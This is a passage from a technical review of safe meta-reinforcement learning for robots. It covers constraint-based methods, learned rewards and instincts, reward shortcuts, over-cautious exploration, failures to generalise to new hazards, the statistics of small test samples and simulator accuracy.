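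The theorems apply to exact beliefs and values. The practical algorithm, ISDAC, replaces both with neural network estimates, so it has no proven violation rate. One policy proposes an action, and if the estimated safety value is too low, a second policy trained only for safety chooses instead. This lets the agent reject a dangerous first action in a new task if training has prepared it for that kind of task.

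The experiments used the simulated HalfCheetah robot with a speed limit. In one benchmark, the robot had to run forwards or backwards. In the other, it had to match a target speed, which was above the limit in about half of the tasks. ISDAC had almost no violations in either benchmark and earned competitive rewards. PEARL, a standard meta-learning method, had many violations. A version of PEARL with a constraint on average cost had fewer, but still a substantial number. Each result comes from three runs.

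However, these benchmarks do not test the main idea. Within each benchmark, only the reward changed between tasks, while the speed limit and the robot's physics stayed the same, so the agent had to identify the task to earn a high reward but not to know which actions were safe. A fair test would need a hidden difference between tasks that affects safety, such as the disabled joints in MESA's experiments.

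### Comparison with learned rewards and instincts

The table compares these methods with learned rewards and instinct networks.

| Method | Labels needed | When the signal acts | Guarantee | New task outside the training set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned reward (Zheng and colleagues) | Extrinsic reward, in training and in the new task | After the action, through learning | None | Still worked after a change of controls, but violations not counted |
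| Instinct network (Grbic and Risi) | Violations in training only | Before each action | None | 2021 version worked with hazards in new positions, but no test of new kinds of hazard |
| MESA (Luo and colleagues) | Violations, in training and in the new environment | Before each action | None | Fewer violations than the multi-task critic when joints lost only part of their power |
| Safety policy (Pecqueux-Guézénec and colleagues) | Distance from failure, in the simulator | Before an action, once the state is too risky | None | Handles new goals but relies on the same physics |
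| Constrained meta-learning (Ni and Kamgarpour) | Constraint value of every step, in training and in the new task | Before each episode | Each policy meets the constraint on average, with high probability | Guarantee no longer applies |
| Frozen network with a cost limit (Moeini and colleagues) | Cost of every step, in training and in the new task | As part of choosing each action | None for the trained network | Better than baselines with goals and obstacles in new positions |
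| Reachability (Li and colleagues) | Constraint value of every state visited, in training and in the new task | Before each action | For exact values only, not for ISDAC | No test |

The learned reward needs the fewest labels, but only if the extrinsic reward already penalises harm. An instinct network needs violation labels in training but can then work from sensor input alone. This is an advantage in a real house, where a robot may have no reliable signal that it has just come close to falling. MESA and the two 2026 methods need such a signal in the new task as well as in training.

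An early warning is useful only if the agent has something safer to do. MESA, ISDAC and the switching method all train a separate policy to provide safer actions. If that policy is poor, detecting danger may not prevent an accident, as with a drone that detects a stall but has never learned to recover from one. An instinct network has the same weakness if the movements it produces are poor.

The only formal guarantee for a new task covers average cost and requires the task to come from the training distribution. Ni and Kamgarpour leave changes in the distribution to future work. Exact beliefs have a similar limit, because Bayes' rule cannot raise a task's probability from zero. A robot trained only on carpet and wood would have to interpret an icy landing as one of the two.

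No published experiment appears to compare any of these risk or constraint methods with a meta-learned reward, an action bias or an instinct network on the same task. Luo and colleagues describe Grbic and Risi's instinct network as a single safety filter but did not include it as a baseline. Few experiments compare the newer methods with each other either. Ni and Kamgarpour compared their method with a 2025 algorithm by Xu and Zhu. Moeini and colleagues did the same, but on different tasks. Li and colleagues left that algorithm out because they could not get it to perform well with the amount of training they allowed.

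## Does the learned caution hold outside the tasks it was trained on?

An outer loop can select only against failures that occur in its simulated lifetimes. If none of the simulated houses had a wet landing, training did not teach the robot to be careful on one. A single extra button made one reward found by search useless, and some meta-trained agents have learned to avoid exploring altogether. Many of the safety results also come from 20 runs or fewer, too few to rule out frequent accidents.

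### A searched reward and a reset button

In *Found by Search, Broken by a Shortcut*, Metoyer (2026) searched for a good intrinsic reward, tested it on a new task, and then gave agents a way to cheat.

The reward imitates bodily needs. An agent in a grid world has four of them, for seeing new views, picking objects up, dropping them, and opening or closing doors or boxes. Each need h starts at 0.5 in every episode and stays between 0 and 1. The matching event lowers the need by an amount called its relief, and the need may slowly refill. The agent's reward is the fall in a weighted sum of squares:

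$$r_t=V(h_t)-V(h_{t+1}),\qquad V(h)=\sum_{k=1}^{4}w_k h_k^2$$

Each of the four needs has a weight, a relief and a refill rate, so twelve numbers define a reward function. In the reward function that Metoyer later tested for cheating, the pickup need has a weight of 0.632, a relief of 0.633 and no refill. The first pickup of an episode lowers the need from 0.5 to 0 and gives a reward of 0.632 × 0.5² ≈ 0.16, and later pickups give no reward.

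Metoyer compared random search with CMA-ES, an evolution strategy. Each method tested 120 candidate rewards, but CMA-ES drew them ten at a time and shifted its sampling towards the best. For each candidate, Metoyer used PPO to train six new agents for 2 million steps each, three on each of two tasks that required fetching a key and unlocking a door. A candidate's score was its agents' average success rate over the whole of training, so a reward that led to slow learning scored poorly.

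Metoyer then retested the three best candidates from each method with fresh agents. All three from CMA-ES scored lower than before, and all three from random search scored higher. The CMA-ES winner fell from 0.692 to 0.596, while the random-search winner rose from 0.610 to 0.632. The first scores were probably partly luck, as often happens when a search picks the best of many noisy results. Metoyer suggests that random search kept up because only a few yes-or-no choices mattered, such as whether a pickup earned anything.

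In the final test, 20 new agents learned each task with each reward. The table gives average success rates over training. KeyCorridor, which has several doors, was not used in the search.

| Reward | DoorKey (training) | UnlockPickup (training) | KeyCorridor (new) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task reward only | 0.286 | 0.003 | 0.004 |
| With novelty bonus | 0.603 | 0.006 | 0.064 |
| With random-search winner | 0.867 | 0.294 | 0.298 |
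| With CMA-ES winner | 0.837 | 0.349 | 0.457 |
| With hand-designed needs | 0.903 | 0.073 | 0.768 |

The winning CMA-ES reward clearly helped on the new task, and Metoyer had publicly registered the comparisons with the first three rewards before starting the search. Still, only 4 of the 20 agents mastered KeyCorridor with it, while all 20 did with the hand-designed reward. In that task, the hand-designed reward gave bonuses for new views, picking up a key but no other object, and opening the locked door but no other door. The CMA-ES reward gave a bonus for the first door or box of any kind. The claim of transfer also depends on this one task.

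Metoyer then retrained agents on DoorKey with the CMA-ES winner, but made the grid world's "done" action, which normally has no effect, reset all four needs to zero. The average success rate fell from 0.829 to 0.136, and the number of agents that mastered the task fell from 20 to 4. The retrained agents did worse than agents with no intrinsic reward.

This happened even though the reward has an upper limit. Over an episode, the falls in V add up to its starting value minus its final value, so the agent cannot collect more than the starting value, about 0.64. Solving DoorKey quickly earns a task reward of about 0.97. The best plan would therefore be to press the button and then solve the task.

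Pressing the button breaks the link between the reward and the key. One press gives the full reward of 0.64, and the pickup, drop and door needs then stay at zero for the rest of the episode, so fetching the key brings no intrinsic reward. An untrained agent that picks among seven actions at random has a 79 per cent chance of pressing the button within ten steps, usually before it has found anything useful. This probably explains much of the collapse. Late in training, the agents pressed the button on 7.9 per cent of steps, less often than a random agent would, so they were not fixated on it, but their behaviour was still close to random.

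*Satisfied, Not Solving* (Metoyer, 2026), an earlier paper, found the same problem in a hand-designed reward. With a reset button, agents mastered DoorKey in 2 of 80 runs, compared with 71 of 80 without one. On all 200 layouts Metoyer checked, some route that solved the task earned more than any behaviour that did not, but PPO failed to learn such a route. Agents mastered the task in every run when each button press carried a penalty of 0.1, but a designer can add such a penalty only for a shortcut that someone has noticed.

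None of these tasks contained a hazard, so the experiments show a loss of useful guidance rather than a loss of caution. But a learned penalty could fail in a similar way. Suppose the robot receives a penalty whenever its camera shows a dark gap in the floor. If the real robot can tilt its camera and the simulated ones could not, it can avoid the penalty by looking at the ceiling, even though the stairs are still a hazard. An action bias gives the agent less reason to look away, because the bias is not part of its reward. The bias would still stop working if the camera happened to point the wrong way.

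### Agents that learn not to explore

Too much caution is also a risk. Norman and Clune found in *First-Explore, then Exploit* that agents meta-trained to maximise total reward can learn not to explore if exploring lowers reward at first. A large penalty for violations could make this worse, because early mistakes would lower reward further.

Their simplest example is a bandit with ten arms and 100 pulls. The first arm always pays 0.5. In each new bandit, the average payouts of the other nine come from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, so the best of them usually pays much more than 0.5. A good agent tries the other arms early and then keeps pulling the best one.

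An untrained agent pulls arms at random and earns about 100 × 0.05 = 5 points. It may find an arm that pays 2, but it hasn't yet learned to go back to it. Each pull of an unfamiliar arm earns 0.5 points less on average than a pull of the first arm and brings this agent no later benefit. Training therefore moves it towards the first arm, where it can earn 50 points. Once it pulls only that arm, it no longer gets the experience that would teach it to return to better ones.

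The researchers trained RL², the recurrent method that Zheng and colleagues also used for comparison, five times. In four of those runs, it learned to pull only the first arm and scored exactly 50 points. They also ran a version in which the first arm gave 0 points, so that trying other arms did not lower the score on average.

| Method | First arm pays 0.5 | First arm pays 0 |
|---|---|---|
| First-Explore | 127.7 | 128.4 |
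| Thompson sampling | 123.3 | 122.7 |
| UCB | 116.8 | 116.1 |
| RL² | 56.1 | 117.9 |

RL² received less than half as much reward when the first arm was better. The change hardly affected Thompson sampling and UCB, because these hand-designed bandit rules have built-in ways to use what they find.

A second task shows how reliable an agent must be before exploration pays. It takes place in a dark grid with hidden objects worth between −4 and 2 points, which return in every episode. An unknown object is worth −1 on average. One in three is positive, with an average value of 1, so if the agent returns only to positive objects, each later episode adds an expected 1/3. Visiting an unknown object pays off only if

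$$-1+\tfrac{n}{3}>0$$

where n is the number of later episodes in which the agent correctly uses what it learned. It needs more than three. With nine episodes left, an agent that does this less than a third of the time is better off standing still, and RL² learned to do almost exactly that. Longer training did not help. HyperX, a method that adds a bonus for novelty during meta-training, also ended up mostly staying still as the bonus faded, even with ten times as much training.

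Norman and Clune's remedy, First-Explore, trains two policies. The exploit policy tries to earn as much as possible in one episode, using what earlier episodes revealed. The explore policy is trained only on how well the exploit policy does afterwards, not on the reward it earns itself. After training, the researchers test how many exploratory episodes to run before switching to the exploit policy. First-Explore earned 2.0 points in the dark grid, compared with 0.2 for RL². In a maze where 70 per cent of the goals were traps, RL² learned to turn on the spot and earned 0, while First-Explore earned 0.47 out of a possible 0.64.

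This solves excessive caution by removing the reason for caution while exploring. If the robot's explore policy falls down the stairs, the −100 does not count against it, and the fall may provide useful information. Norman and Clune warn about this risk, giving the example of a robot chef that endangers people while trying a new recipe. They suggest adding a safety penalty to the explore policy but did not test one. A large penalty could bring back some of the excessive caution, though the explore policy still would not have to earn task reward while gathering information.

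Learned rewards and action biases may be less prone to this trap than RL². In both Zheng and colleagues' design and Sandbrink and colleagues', a new agent already has a learning rule that favours whatever has earned reward, so exploration can be useful from the first simulated lifetime. Zheng and colleagues' learned reward led agents to try object A, although A was worth less on average than C. No one appears to have tested either design on a problem where exploration loses as much reward as in Norman and Clune's.

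### Hazards that were missing from training

A penalty learned across simulated houses may protect a robot from stairwells in a new house but still fail at an open lift shaft. In *Generalizing from a few environments in safety-critical reinforcement learning*, Kenton, Filos and colleagues (2019) studied a simpler case, in which the test environments were new but of the same kind as the training ones. In a grid world, standard agents that performed near-optimally on 1,000 training environments still caused catastrophes in unseen ones.

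Two additions reduced the number of catastrophes without eliminating them: an ensemble of separately trained networks, whose disagreement indicates uncertainty, and a classifier that recognised and blocked dangerous actions. In CoinRun, a more complex platform game, similar methods made no significant difference, but the ensemble's uncertainty helped predict a catastrophe a few steps ahead, which could give a person time to intervene.

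These were ordinary reinforcement learning agents with no explicit safety constraint. *Safety Generalization Under Distribution Shift in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Kwon, Lamp and Feng, 2026) tested eight algorithms designed for safety on simulated diabetes treatment and found similar failures. Policies that met the safety constraints during training often violated them on patients they had not trained on. The patients covered three types of diabetes and three age groups. They all faced the same basic danger, blood sugar that is too high or too low, but their bodies responded differently to a dose.

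The researchers then added a shield, which uses a learned model of the patient to block unsafe actions before they take effect. For two of the stronger algorithms, the shield increased the time blood sugar stayed in the target range by 13 to 14 per cent. This supports checking actions before carrying them out, provided the model is accurate enough for the new patient.

*Adaptive Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning under Hidden-Parameter Dynamics Shifts* (2025) tested simulated robots whose physical properties lay outside the training range. A shield that adapts to the changed physics, combined with a modified training objective, kept violations low and rewards high. Either part alone was less effective, and methods that could not adapt did worse. *Safe and Generalizable Hierarchical Multi-Agent RL via Constraint Manifold Control* (2026) trained agents in groups of three, then tested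 them in the same space with more agents and obstacles. The baseline methods became unsafe as the groups grew, while a controller that enforces the constraints directly remained safe.

These results suggest that caution is more likely to carry over if something checks each action against the current situation, but none of them come from tests of caution learned across lifetimes. The closest such tests used familiar kinds of hazard, such as the 2021 instinct network's hazard zones in new positions or Moeini and colleagues' obstacles outside the training range. Sandbrink and colleagues' bias did worse than a simple random rule at a level of volatility it had not trained on, but no arm in that task was dangerous. There appears to be no published test of a meta-learned reward, bias or instinct on a new kind of hazard.

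### How much do twenty clean runs prove?

Suppose a robot completes 20 independent test runs without a violation. If its true chance of a violation is p per run, the probability of this result is (1 − p)²⁰. To find the largest p that is still reasonably compatible with the result, we set that probability to 5 per cent:

$$(1-p)^{20}=0.05\quad\Rightarrow\quad p=1-0.05^{1/20}\approx0.139$$

A robot that has an accident in about 14 per cent of its runs would still pass this test, with no accidents in 20 runs, one time in twenty. If a robot passes, we can say with 95 per cent confidence only that its accident rate is no higher than about 14 per cent. At that rate, about 139 of 1,000 robots making one run each could have an accident. Metoyer gives a higher upper limit of 17 per cent for 0 accidents in 20 runs, because that interval allows for error in both directions.

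To support a claim of at most 1 violation in 1,000 runs, the number of clean runs must satisfy

$$n\ge\frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln 0.999}\approx2{,}994.2$$

which means 2,995 runs without a single violation. A quick approximation is to divide 3 by the rate.

| Clean runs | Highest rate still compatible at 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 3 | 63% |
| 6 | 39% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 2,995 | 0.1% |

Most of the studies are near the top of this table. Li and colleagues based each result on three training runs, and Gao and colleagues on six. Grbic and Risi averaged 0.05 violations across 20 repetitions. If that was a single violation in one repetition, the true rate could be as high as 22 per cent.

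Counting individual moves instead of runs would give a much larger sample, but moves within a run are not independent. If a robot safely passes the same stairwell 4,000 times with the same policy, we learn little about how it would handle other stairwells. Training twenty new agents with one evolved instinct tests only that instinct, and another run of the same genetic algorithm might produce a worse one. To measure how reliable the method is, researchers would have to repeat the whole outer loop many times.

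Selection makes a clean record even less informative. If 480 candidates each have a 10 per cent chance of a violation per run and each is tested 20 times, about 58 of them (12 per cent) will have no violations by luck. An outer loop that rewards safety will choose from among these 58, even though they are no safer than the rest. Researchers need to retest the chosen candidate on fresh runs, as Metoyer did with the searched rewards.

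### The accidents move to the simulator

Outer-loop training moves harmful trial and error into a simulator, where the number of accidents can be very large. In the 2020 instinct study, one generation took 3.84 million exploratory moves, and a violation only lowered a candidate's fitness. The agents without any meta-training had 75.9 violations, which gives a rough idea of the rate to expect at the start. If those violations came from 4,000 moves, as the paper's move count suggests, an equally careless first generation would enter the hazard zones about 73,000 times. If one move in a thousand took place on a real robot, that generation would commit about 73 real violations.

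Simulated moves can be very cheap. Metoyer used about 3.1 billion of them to search for rewards, for roughly 22 dollars of computing. Those moves took place in simple grid worlds, and a detailed simulation of a robot in a house would cost far more per move. But it is harder to make the simulation accurate where accuracy matters most.

A danger has to appear in the simulator often enough for the outer loop to respond to it. Suppose an unstable stair appears in one simulated lifetime in 10,000. A generation of 480 agents with four goals each has 1,920 lifetimes, so about five generations in six would not include the stair. When it did appear, it would usually harm one candidate, which might be no more careless than the others. A designer can make rare dangers more common in the simulation than in reality, but only the dangers they have thought of.

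The cues in simulation also have to match those in the real world. An instinct that responds to a simulated distance sensor is useful only if the real sensor gives a similar reading at the edge of a staircase. Dust or sunlight could change that reading even though the danger is the same.

Errors in the physics can be especially dangerous because optimisation tends to remove any safety margin that reduces reward. A robot moving at 1 metre per second needs about 10 centimetres to stop if the coefficient of friction is 0.5, and about 25 centimetres if it is 0.2. If the simulator uses 0.5 everywhere and the short route gives the robot more reward, the outer loop may train it to brake just over 10 centimetres from the stairs. On a real polished floor, it would slide over the edge. Varying the friction between simulated houses would protect against this, but a robot that cannot tell one floor from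 another would have to keep the longer distance everywhere.

Engineers can learn how slippery the real floors are only by testing the robot on them. The most useful tests are close to the limit, where the robot may fail to stop, so engineers should run them on level ground or with a barrier across the stairs.
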